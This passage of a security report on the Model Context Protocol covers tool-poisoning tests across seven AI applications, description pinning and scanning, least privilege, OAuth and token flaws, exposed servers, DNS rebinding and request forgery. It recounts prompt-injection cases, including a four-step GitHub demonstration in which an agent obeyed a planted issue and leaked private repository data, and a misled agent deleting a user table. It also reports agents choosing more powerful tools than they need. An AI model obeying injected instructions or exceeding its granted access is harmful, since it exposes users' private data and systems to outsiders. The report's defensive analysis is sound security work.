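Their 22.6% for poisoned definitions is close to Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9% across all scenarios, but the agreement means little because each average depends on which models and attacks the researchers chose. DeepSeek-R1, for example, failed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. The scenarios and the definition of success differed, and the provider may have served a different version under the same name. Both studies also used fixed attacks, some of which resemble published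 examples that newer models may have seen in training. A rate of 0.4% is good evidence that Fable 5 resists known attacks, but an attacker who adapts to the model may do better.

### Seven applications against four attacks

People normally use finished applications, which may add warnings and confirmation prompts that a framework lacks. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe testing seven such applications in November 2025, which they call "clients" although MCP's term is "hosts". They connected each application to a malicious server and tried four kinds of poisoned description, intended to make it read private files, log the user's tool use, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet.

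| Application | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
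| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

Of the 28 pairings, 16 blocked the attack, seven limited it and five let it succeed. Cline gave the clearest warnings, which named the suspected injection and explained the concern. Claude Desktop refused the harmful requests and usually said why. Cursor complied with all four attacks without showing a security warning. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only after an explicit instruction, so that result is less alarming than the others.

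Some of the attacks in the table failed without being detected. The deceptive link failed in Claude Code and Gemini CLI because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that no such link could appear. In many other cases, the model refused and the application itself did nothing. Five of the seven applications did not check descriptions when a server registered its tools, and the other two checked them only partly.

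Huang and colleagues' test cannot support their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, because the applications did not all run on the same model. Cursor ran on its default model selection, so its four failures may reflect a weaker model, missing checks or both. Huang and colleagues also do not report how often they repeated each test, and a model can respond differently to the same request. The results do show that popular applications had serious gaps in late 2025, but they are too few and too old to rank the same applications today.

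### Showing and pinning the description

The most direct defence against tool poisoning is to show users the whole description before they approve a tool. In the November 2025 test, Cline and Claude Code did this on their setup pages, but the information was harder to find once the agent was working. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A host can make these values easier to check by wrapping the text and showing recipients' names beside their numbers.

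Showing users a tool's full description helps only if they read the technical text closely, perhaps for dozens of tools. It would not have exposed the WhatsApp attack at installation, when the description was harmless.

Pinning detects changes made to a tool after the user has approved it. The host computes a hash, a short code derived from a text, from each tool's description and schema, and stores it with the user's approval. It computes the hash again at every later connection. If the two hashes differ, the text has changed, and the host withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new version.

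The stored code has to persist across restarts. Frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's test requested the list of tools at most once per session, and Invariant Labs' server changed its description between sessions. A host that compared descriptions only within one session would have missed the change. None of the frameworks compared descriptions.

Pinning relies on the first review to catch a misleading description. The hash depends only on the text, so if the company approves a poisoned translator, the poisoned description will keep matching its stored hash. A reviewer may also have approved the translator before the assistant could send email, so adding a server is a reason to read the existing descriptions again. Pinning also covers only the definition, so the server's code can change while the description stays the same.

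### Asking again after a change

Once a host detects a change, someone has to decide whether to accept it, and most changes are probably innocent. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing servers, reports that developers had modified 32.5% of a sample's original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. At that rate, an employee with 30 tools would have about ten modified definitions to review over time. If the host asks the same vague question each time, she will soon approve by habit. Showing only the changed words would make each decision quicker and a suspicious addition easier to see.

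A company can have a reviewer check changes to tool descriptions. Microsoft advises treating these changes like changes to the agent's standing instructions, because the model reads both. The reviewer can approve each new version once for all staff.

Concentrating checks on the MCP servers that change most often seems to work badly. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers on a public list over 89 days. Rechecking the 5% with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Most servers had no history of changes, and many changes came from newly added servers. Bharti instead recommends rechecking whenever the hash changes and periodically reviewing the full list. The study measured the list's short summaries of servers, not the tool descriptions that a model reads, so its rates do not apply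 to tool descriptions, but its reasoning about where to look probably does.

### Scanning descriptions

A scanner can inspect a tool's description before the model reads it, including the first version. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple one that checked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. All the correct detections came from the wording check. The scanner missed some attacks because their instructions were outside the description, and others because its rules did not cover their form.

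Better rules may not solve the problem, as the false alarms show. Six of the nine flagged descriptions legitimately recommended another tool on the same server. Good documentation often explains when a model should use a different tool, and an attack that interferes with another tool can look much the same.

Hao and Tan's static checks covered a wider range of weaknesses, including loose schemas, missing logs and missing validation. They reached an F1 score of 0.727, where 1 would mean no missed problems and no false alarms. It is practical to scan every new or changed definition, and the results can direct a reviewer to the worst cases, but a clean result does not show that a description is safe.

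### Who should do the checking?

Developers of MCP software have mostly declined to guard against changed tool descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that hosts should protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, a widely used framework, answered that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it. Microsoft noted that an attacker would first need control of a server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Haystack's maker, deepset, took a similar view but agreed to make its documentation clearer.

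This position has some merit because a general-purpose library cannot know which servers a company trusts. But it leaves the work to whoever runs the agent, and reviewing calls is the safeguard that failed in the WhatsApp demonstration. A framework could at least store hashes of tool descriptions and report changes, without judging whether the descriptions are honest.

### Keeping servers apart

One server can interfere with another only when both descriptions are in the same context. The support company could run the translator in a separate agent that receives a passage and returns a translation, with no access to customer records or email. The translator's description would then never reach the model that sends the company's messages. This separation works even if the description was deceptive from the start, a case that pinning cannot address and scanning may miss.

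The servers have to be separated in the model's context, because the host would still combine their descriptions if each server only ran in its own process. This separation makes the agent somewhat less convenient, since an agent is useful partly because it can combine tools. Even then, the translation is outside text that could carry an injection back to the main assistant.

Where full separation is impractical, the host can load fewer tools, because a description it never loads cannot mislead the model. Microsoft recommends switching off the option to allow all of a server's tools and enabling only the ones an agent needs. Hosts can also refuse duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does, so that an outside tool cannot pass for a trusted one.

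A server that runs alone can still misuse what the user shares with it. In the attack that Trail of Bits described, the private data was the conversation. An employee who pastes a customer's record into a chat with the translator therefore exposes that record to the same kind of attack.

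## What should an agent be allowed to do with each tool?

The harm a misled agent can do depends on what its tools can access, so the support assistant's database tool should open only the record of the customer who filed the ticket. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

Excessive permissions matter more now that agents more often use tools that can change outside systems. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that modify outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

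### Three questions about every call

Suppose an instruction hidden in ticket 512 leads the assistant to request the record of a customer unrelated to the ticket. The database server first checks who is calling (authentication), and the request passes because it carries the staff member's valid token. The server also checks what the caller may do (authorization), and the request passes again because the token's scope allows reading customer records. But the server cannot tell from the token that the request does not serve the staff member's task.

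In older software, one person usually settled all three questions. A staff member who opened a record by hand was the caller, had the permission and knew why she wanted the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an agent, one party asks for the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credentials and a fourth receives the request. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that OAuth records a user's consent once, before the agent acts, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls that the user didn't foresee.

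Authorization can still reduce the number of bad calls that are possible in the first place.

### How one grant joined public and private repositories

Developers keep code in repositories on GitHub. Anyone can read a public repository and file an issue, such as a bug report, but only people the owner admits can see a private one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an agent copied information from private repositories into a public one. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to a test account through GitHub's official MCP server.

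1. An outsider files an issue on the public repository, with instructions meant for an agent.
2. The account's owner asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue and follows its instructions to read the private repositories.
4. The agent puts what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public repository.

The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. As in the Supabase case, one connection combined untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. Unlike the Supabase agent, which used an administrative account, this agent had only its owner's ordinary access. GitHub keeps outsiders out of private repositories, but the owner can open all of them and had given the agent the same access.

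Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) blames overly broad permissions. The tools could read and write across public and private repositories but needed permission only for particular repositories or operations. The report also attributes the leak to malicious or compromised tools, but the tools in the demonstration were neither, and the model was misled by a GitHub issue.

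The most direct fix is to give the agent access only to the repositories it needs. Invariant Labs also proposed a rule, enforced by software it sells, that an agent may work with only one repository per session. An agent that had read the public issue could not then open a private repository. The rule would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, so developers who often do such work may switch it off.

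GitHub has since added several protections. In August GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens. The scans would not have caught a salary or a travel plan. In December GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode, which withholds issues written by people who lack permission to change the repository's code. This mode would have kept the outsider's issue from the agent, but a developer who wants help with bug reports from the public cannot use it.

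### How often servers ask for too much

In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured excessive permissions in MCP servers that work with databases. They searched 10,862 records in two public collections, identified 272 servers that use SQL, the standard language for database queries, and obtained the code of 254. They then compared the permissions that each server's setup instructions requested with the operations in its code. They assigned each to one of three levels: reading data, changing data or administering the database.

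In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level of access than the code appeared to need. Forty-seven called for full administrative control, although 31 of those servers only read and inserted data. One recommended the most powerful type of account to read three tables. The researchers also found working passwords or other credentials in the files of 46 servers (18.1%), where anyone who could read the code could copy them.

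These figures describe published instructions, and a careful company may set up a narrower account than the instructions suggest. Some servers may also need more access than their code shows, because the comparison left out queries that are built only when the server runs. However, the three levels are too coarse to catch some excess access. A server that needs one table but can read the whole database counts as correctly limited, even though this is the most worrying kind of excess for a support desk.

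To show the consequences of excess permissions, Ma and colleagues gave an administrative database account to a reporting server that only needed to read data. Misleading text in the agent's context led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database allowed the deletion because the account had permission, and the log recorded it as an administrative operation by an authenticated account.

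A company can check how powerful a server is before installing it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool for this, mcp-sec-audit. Its static check searches code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands or writing files. Its dynamic check runs the server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, then sends it hostile inputs and records what it does.

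The static check flagged 367 of 491 samples from the MCPTox benchmark (74.7%). Of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, it flagged the two written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it could not analyse. The dynamic check flagged all nine.

The perfect score is less impressive because Huang and colleagues did not test harmless servers, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Five of the nine servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated software packages to a deceptive name. That risk score probably reflected something the five servers had in common, such as how they start up. More fundamentally, the tool detects what a server can do, which may be exactly what the server is for. A file editor, for example, is supposed to write files, so a reviewer still has to compare the list of abilities with the server's job.

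Unneeded permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) explores two ways to change this: instructing agents to prefer the least powerful tool, and training them further to use extra privilege only as a last resort. A company's simpler option is to leave the powerful tool out.

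### Why access to a server often means access to all its tools

MCP's authorization rules cover the connection between a client and a server but do not require a separate credential for each tool. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that an agent which has authenticated to a server implicitly gains access to every tool the server offers. If the ticket server can read, answer, close and delete tickets, a company that connects the assistant so that it can read tickets may also have given it the power to delete them.

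A server's developer can prevent this by checking the token's scope before each tool runs. But the NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. By contrast, GitHub (2026) has used OAuth scopes since January to manage which tools are available on its server. This limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it restricts the agent to particular repositories only if the scopes do.

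The tools on a server also tend to share its credentials. If the ticket server holds one powerful key to the ticketing system, its reading tool and its deleting tool both use that key. An attacker who takes over the server can do everything the key allows. Permissions also build up over time because, as *MCP-38* notes, developers request additional scopes for new features and do not remove the old ones when a feature is dropped.

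### A confused deputy without a misled model

In the Supabase and GitHub cases, text misled a model into using its authority for an outsider. The Model Context Protocol security guidance describes a confused deputy problem that doesn't involve a model, because the mistake happens while a user is granting access.

It concerns proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to one outside service. Suppose the support company runs a proxy in front of its vendor's ticketing system. Staff use several AI applications, and each is a separate client of the proxy. The vendor sees only the proxy, which identifies itself with the same client ID every time. An attack is possible when all four of these conditions hold:

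- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the vendor's authorization server.
- The proxy lets new clients register themselves and gives each its own ID.
- The vendor's authorization server stores a cookie, a small record in the user's browser, after she first consents.
- The proxy does not obtain her consent for each client before it sends her to the vendor.

A staff member approves her own assistant, and the cookie records her consent under the proxy's ID. Later, an attacker registers a client with the proxy and gets her to open a link that requests access for that client. The vendor recognises the proxy's ID and the cookie, so it skips its consent page, even though she approved only her own assistant. The attacker's client then receives access to the tickets in her name.

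The proxy can block this attack by requiring consent for each client. It keeps a list of the clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the vendor. Since the attacker's client is not on her list, the proxy stops and shows her a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the token. The vendor's cookie can't bypass this page because the request has not yet reached the vendor. The attacker would have to persuade her to approve an unfamiliar program.

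Removing any of the other conditions would also stop this attack, but the proxy's operator does not control the vendor's cookies and may be unable to get a separate ID for each client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires consent for each client that registers itself with such a proxy. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) now discourages self-registration and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

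### Why a server must reject another service's token

In token passthrough, a server accepts a token that was not meant for it and forwards it unchanged to another service. Developers may find this convenient because the server needs no credential of its own. MCP forbids servers from either accepting or forwarding such tokens.

If a server accepts tokens meant for other services, the operators of those services can reuse their users' tokens to access it. Suppose the assistant sends the outside translation server a token from the company's sign-in system. If the database server accepts any valid token from that system, the translation server's operator can present the same token there and read customer records. With an audience check, the database server rejects the token because it names the translation server as its intended recipient.

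The check works only if the token names its audience, and according to the guidance, some authorization servers do not support this. A company should confirm that its own server does before relying on the check.

Forwarding tokens causes further problems even when everyone is honest. If the ticket server passes on whatever token it receives, the ticketing system may treat that token as already checked. Clients that can use the same token directly with the ticketing system can bypass the ticket server's rate limits. The logs may also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

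### Asking for more only when needed

Model Context Protocol guidance recommends that a client start with a small set of scopes that covers only low-risk operations such as reading. If the client later tries an operation outside those scopes, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the authorization server for a new token, with the user's consent where needed. This process is called step-up authorization. The support assistant could start with permission to read tickets and request permission to close one when a staff member first asks it to.

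Narrow permission grants limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. They also make the token easier to revoke, because fewer tasks depend on it, and they shorten the consent page, so users are more likely to read it. Each step-up authorization leaves a record of when the agent gained a permission.

In practice, clients can end up with more scopes than they need. If a server does not specify which scopes a client needs, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the basics, but the guidance lists publishing every scope as a common mistake. Clients are also supposed to keep their earlier scopes when they request a new one, so an assistant that runs for a month may collect them all. A company can prevent this buildup by starting each new task with the small set again.

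A misled model can trigger a step-up as easily as one that hasn't been misled, because any attempted call that needs more permission prompts a request for it. Whoever approves the request has to check whether the task needs that permission, as with any other approval prompt.

It can also be hard to say which scope is narrowest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, where several scopes can permit the same operation and Google leaves the choice to the developer. For example, one scope might allow reading all tickets, while another allows reading and editing the tickets in one folder. Both let the assistant read a ticket in that folder, but neither scope contains the other. The folder scope may be safer for the support desk because it limits whose data the assistant can see.

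### Short-lived tokens and token exchange

MCP recommends short lifetimes for access tokens but does not require them. Clients obtain new access tokens with longer-lasting credentials called refresh tokens. If a client cannot keep a secret, as with a desktop application, MCP requires the authorization server to replace its refresh token regularly.

David (2026) reports in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that an attacker exploited a flaw in the MCP server of the German web host Mittwald, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token stands in for a completed login, so the attacker needed no passwords. Shorter token lifetimes would not fully solve this kind of problem, because an attacker who can keep reading from the server can collect each new token. Narrow scopes would still limit what the attacker could do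 with each token.

Token exchange, unlike passthrough, gives a server a way to identify both itself and its user to the next service. The ticket server presents its own credential and the staff member's token to the authorization server, and receives a new token for the ticketing system. Otsuka and colleagues explain that this token can list the user and the agent separately. The ticketing system can then apply the staff member's own limits and record that the assistant acted for her. If the ticket server used one shared account, the ticketing system could identify only that account.

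Shared credentials remain common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. Token exchange also becomes harder when one agent hands work to another. Each new token should carry no more permissions than the one before it, but no widely used standard lets every service along the way verify this.

### Replacing free database queries with one lookup

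The support assistant's database tool accepts whatever query the model writes. The company could replace it with a tool that does one job:

1. The staff member opens ticket 512, and the host requests a short-lived token that names her, the assistant and this ticket.
2. The model calls the lookup tool, which takes no arguments.
3. The server verifies the token and reads the ticket number from it.
4. The server finds the customer who filed the ticket and runs a fixed query for her name, orders and refund status.

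Because the model supplies neither a customer's name nor a ticket number, injected text cannot redirect the lookup to someone else. If the tool accepted a ticket number from the model, an attacker could try to make the model enter a different one. Similarly, under the official guidance on saved state, the server should take the user's identity from the verified token, not from a value the client sends.

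The lookup is only as reliable as the link between the ticket and the customer. If anyone can type another person's email address into the support form, the tool will fetch that person's record. The host must also give each ticket a fresh context. Otherwise, the record fetched for ticket 511 will still be in the context when the model reads ticket 512.

The server's database account should have equally narrow permissions, so that a flaw in the server does not expose the whole database. Ma and colleagues consider a separate, minimal account for each server a strong baseline, but they note that servers often share accounts. Their system, MAP, runs on the database's host computer and enforces a limit outside the server. It identifies which program sent a query and blocks the query if it exceeds that program's permission level. In tests with 123 working servers, MAP added an average of 28 microseconds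 per query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. It could stop a read-only tool from deleting a table, but not from reading the wrong customer's record, so the company would still need the lookup.

The same approach works for the assistant's other tools.

| Tool | General version | Single-purpose version | What a misled model could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read, answer, close or delete any ticket | Read and answer the current ticket | Give this customer a wrong answer |
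| Customer data | Run any query | Look up the current ticket's customer | Use this customer's details wrongly |
| Email | Write to any address | Write to the address on this customer's account | Send this customer a harmful message |

Single-purpose tools take more work to build and answer fewer questions. A manager who wants to know how many customers had late refunds this month would need another tool, perhaps one that returns only totals. More tools also mean more definitions in the model's context. GitHub merged its tools for managing projects into three, which halved the space their definitions took up, saving about 23,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). It kept one tool for writing and two for reading, which is probably the most important separation to preserve when merging tools.

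### Misuse of a permission the task needs

Least privilege cannot prevent an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. The support assistant has to read this customer's record and write to her. If misled, it could promise her a refund that the company does not owe, and every server involved would receive a valid token and a request for a permitted action. An agent confined to one public repository could still make a harmful change there. Andon Labs' vending-machine agent needed permission to set prices, and GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, exploited that permission.

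Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An assistant that works through the queue overnight opens hundreds of records, one at a time and each for a good reason. A server that checks each call separately would not detect the assistant gathering the records into a list. Surapani and colleagues name limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

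A company can narrow even the permissions an agent needs. For example, a refund tool could be limited to paying no more than the price of the order, and only to the card used for the purchase. An attacker could then not send money to a stranger's account or claim more than the order was worth. But a customer could still trick the agent into refunding an order she was happy with, unless a person or a separate rule checks that refund.

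## What can go wrong on the connection between agent and tool?

Narrow permissions protect a customer's record only if the server checks who is calling. If the support company's database server answers anyone who connects, an outsider can read the records directly, without misleading the assistant.

### What each transport exposes

With the stdio transport, the server does not listen on a network, so outsiders and websites have no address to connect to. Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends stdio for local servers. But without a sandbox, the server usually has all the user's privileges. A careless setup may also leave the server's passwords and keys in a plain text file.

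A host starts a stdio server by running a command, so anyone who can change the host's settings can choose what runs. Under the guidance, a host that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command in full and wait for approval.

Anyone who can reach an HTTP server's address can try to use it, so the server has to authenticate its callers and check which website a request came from. It also needs encryption, usually through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard that protects HTTPS websites. Without it, others on the network can read the access token as it passes, which makes a login of little use. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reports 492 MCP servers with neither client authentication nor encryption.

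Developers also run HTTP servers on their own computers, and this can combine the weaknesses of both transports. The server has the developer's privileges and listens for connections, often without requiring a login because the developer assumes nobody else can reach it.

### Servers that answer anyone

Several groups have counted MCP servers that anyone on the internet can reach, but they disagree about what counts as unauthenticated. A server may show anyone its list of tools but refuse anonymous calls, or it may lack OAuth but require a fixed key.

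Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that by 28 April 2026 it had found 12,520 MCP services that answered without a login. About 90 of them listed tools with names such as "run command". Censys read the tool lists but never called a tool, so some of these tools may not work or may require their own key. Its count passed 21,000 by 6 May, but scanning had begun only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from finding servers that already existed.

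For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched two databases of internet-connected systems and used test connections to confirm 7,973 live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) combined eleven public sources and scanned servers four times in July. In the third scan, 106 of 464 servers let a caller use tools without any credential. The paper also reports that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, but some of those were protected by a key. The population also changes quickly, and 193 of the 464 servers were gone three days after the third scan.

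The newest figure is that 53% of remote servers lack authentication. It comes from *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026), a blog post of 2 December that uses data from the service AllMCPs. The post is weaker evidence than the two research papers because it is one engineer's account of a third party's data.

For *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, the cloud security company Wiz also called some of the tools, which most counts of exposed servers don't do. About 70% of the exposed servers returned their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data when called.

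| Source | Date | Meaning of "unauthenticated" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Answered an anonymous scan; no tools called | 12,520 services |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | Offered tools with no authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | 21 July 2026 | Required no credential to call tools | 106 of 464 (23%) |
| Wiz | Undated | Listed all tools; returned real data | About 70%; about 42% |
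| Aleinikov | 2 December 2026 | "Zero auth" | 53% of 8,774 |

The percentages can't show a trend because each group searched different places, and they don't measure harm. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that its operator had mistakenly left without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

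A company may not notice such a leak. Wiz explains that an exposed server uses its own stored credential to fetch data for every caller, so the database receives an ordinary, authorised request and no failed logins set off an alarm. The company has to find the server before an outsider does, and the NSA recommends that companies regularly scan their own networks for MCP servers that lack a login or that nobody approved.

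Even an application with a login page may be unprotected. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a critical flaw that IBM disclosed in October. The flaw was in Langflow, an application for building agents, which had an automatic login that was on by default and gave full administrative access to anyone who requested it. An earlier fix had made the login tokens expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anonymous callers.

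### Websites that reach a local server

Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading data on another. They tell websites apart by name and use the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the numerical address behind each name. In DNS rebinding, the owner of a malicious website changes that address after the page has loaded, so that the name points to the visitor's own computer. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page communicate with a program there. If that program is an MCP server that doesn't require a login, the page can call its tools.

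The Model Context Protocol rules recommend that a local HTTP server accept connections only through localhost, the address a computer uses for itself. This keeps other machines out but does not prevent DNS rebinding, because that attack sends its requests through a browser on the same machine.

The server can defend itself by checking the headers, which are labels sent with every web request. Two of them, Host and Origin, still contain the malicious website's name after the address has changed. MCP requires HTTP servers to check Origin and refuse any request in which its value is invalid. Requiring a token also helps, since the malicious page would not normally have one.

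Three official MCP software development kits, which developers use to build servers, did not provide this protection by default:

- In the Python kit, the protection was off by default for HTTP servers, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities.
- The Rust kit did not check the Host header before version 1.4.0, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*.
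- The Ruby kit checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026), an advisory published on 30 July.

Developers may assume that an official kit follows the specification, so many probably never added the check themselves. They need to update the kit and confirm that the protection is on.

Because of a flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, a website could run commands on a developer's computer (CVE-2025-49596). Inspector includes a local proxy that runs commands to start stdio servers, and the proxy did not authenticate the requests it received. The NSA notes that version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. The proxy now requires a secret token and checks where requests come from. The weakness was in the proxy rather than in the stdio transport.

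### Addresses supplied by a malicious server

Before a user can sign in to a remote server, the client has to find out where to send her. It does so by following addresses that the server supplies:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and gives the address of a document about its sign-in requirements.
2. The client fetches the document, which names an authorization server.
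3. The client fetches that authorization server's description, which lists the addresses for signing in and collecting a token.

A malicious server can put an internal address in any of these places. The client then sends a request from inside the company's network to a system the attacker could not reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery. One serious target is a cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs running in that cloud.

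The danger is greatest when the host runs on a company's servers, where the Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients to take precautions. A client should require HTTPS, refuse private and reserved addresses, and apply the same checks to redirects. The guidance advises developers against writing their own address checks, because attackers can write an internal address in unusual forms that a homemade check misses. A domain name can also resolve to a different address between the check and the request. A company can therefore send these requests through an egress proxy, a gateway for outgoing traffic that blocks internal destinations even when the client's checks miss them.

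MCP servers can have the same flaw when a tool fetches an address that its caller provides. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a researcher's account that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government agency DINUM and an Indonesian city fixed request forgery flaws in their servers. Padilla found the problem in 29 of the 414 servers he tested in depth.

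Opening the sign-in page creates another risk, because the client takes that address from the server too. CVE-2025-6514 was a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets hosts built for local servers connect to remote ones. A malicious server could supply a sign-in address that made mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer. A user might choose a remote server to avoid running a stranger's code, but this flaw removed that protection. Version 0.1.16 fixed it. Under the official guidance, clients must accept only ordinary web addresses and never open them through a command shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

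### How the authorization rules changed

MCP began mainly as a way to connect local programs, and its first version had no authentication requirements for remote servers. Zhou and colleagues trace how later versions added these requirements. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the latest changes.

| Version | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
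| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 became the framework for HTTP connections |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers had to check that a token was meant for them, and clients gained a standard way to find the authorization server |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves through a document at a web address they control |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a response; self-registration is deprecated |

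Authorization is still optional, so a server without a login can conform to every version.

Scans give conflicting evidence about how many servers follow the newer rules. Censys found that 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, whereas Wiz found that nearly all the servers it scanned used the original version. The results probably differ because, under these versions, the client proposed a version and the server accepted it if it could. The scans may therefore have measured which version each scanner proposed.

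Servers that do use OAuth often implement it badly. After a user approves a request, the authorization server sends the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. An attacker who intercepts the code could try to exchange it first. A safeguard called PKCE prevents this by having the client create a one-time secret at the start and send it along with the code during the exchange.

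Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 81, a client could leave out PKCE or use a weaker form of it. In 114, anyone could register a client and have authorization codes sent to any address. An attacker could then send a user a link to the genuine sign-in page and receive the code once she approved. The researchers selected servers that allowed self-registration and that they could test fully, so the 119 are not a representative sample of the 2,428 with OAuth. Their results explain why MCP's maintainers are now phasing out self-registration.

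### What the July 2026 revision changed

In the previous version, a client and server began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier for the client to attach to every later request. If it did, the operator had to send all of that client's requests to the machine that held the session, or share session data among machines. The final specification of 28 July 2026 removes the handshake and the session identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities instead.

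**Issuer checks** guard against mix-up attacks. A client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them may try to trick the client into sending the attacker's server a code from an honest server. The client must now record which authorization server it expects before it sends the user to sign in. If the response names a different issuer, the client must reject it before passing on the code. PKCE alone does not stop this attack, because the client would send the attacker its one-time secret along with the code.

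The final Model Context Protocol authorization rules are weaker than the maintainers' May announcement of the release candidate suggested. The maintainers wrote then that clients must now validate the issuer, but under the final rules authorization servers only "should" name themselves in a response. If a server has not declared that it does so and leaves its name out, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version. The final rules also tie a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so the client cannot present them to another.

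**Routing headers** repeat the type of request and the name of the tool outside the main message. A company's gateway can use them to limit how often staff call the email tool, for example, without reading the email. But a caller could put a harmless tool's name in the header and a dangerous one in the message, so the server must reject a request if the two disagree. Developers can also copy a tool's arguments into headers, but they should not do this with customer details, since gateways often log headers.

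**Cache rules** set how long a client may reuse a list of tools or a resource, and whether a shared system may store it for several users. A refund policy that is the same for everyone can be marked public. A customer's record has to be marked private, or a shared cache might give it to the wrong person. A tool list should also be private if it depends on the user's permissions. The server sets these labels, so a mistake there can expose data even when every login works correctly.

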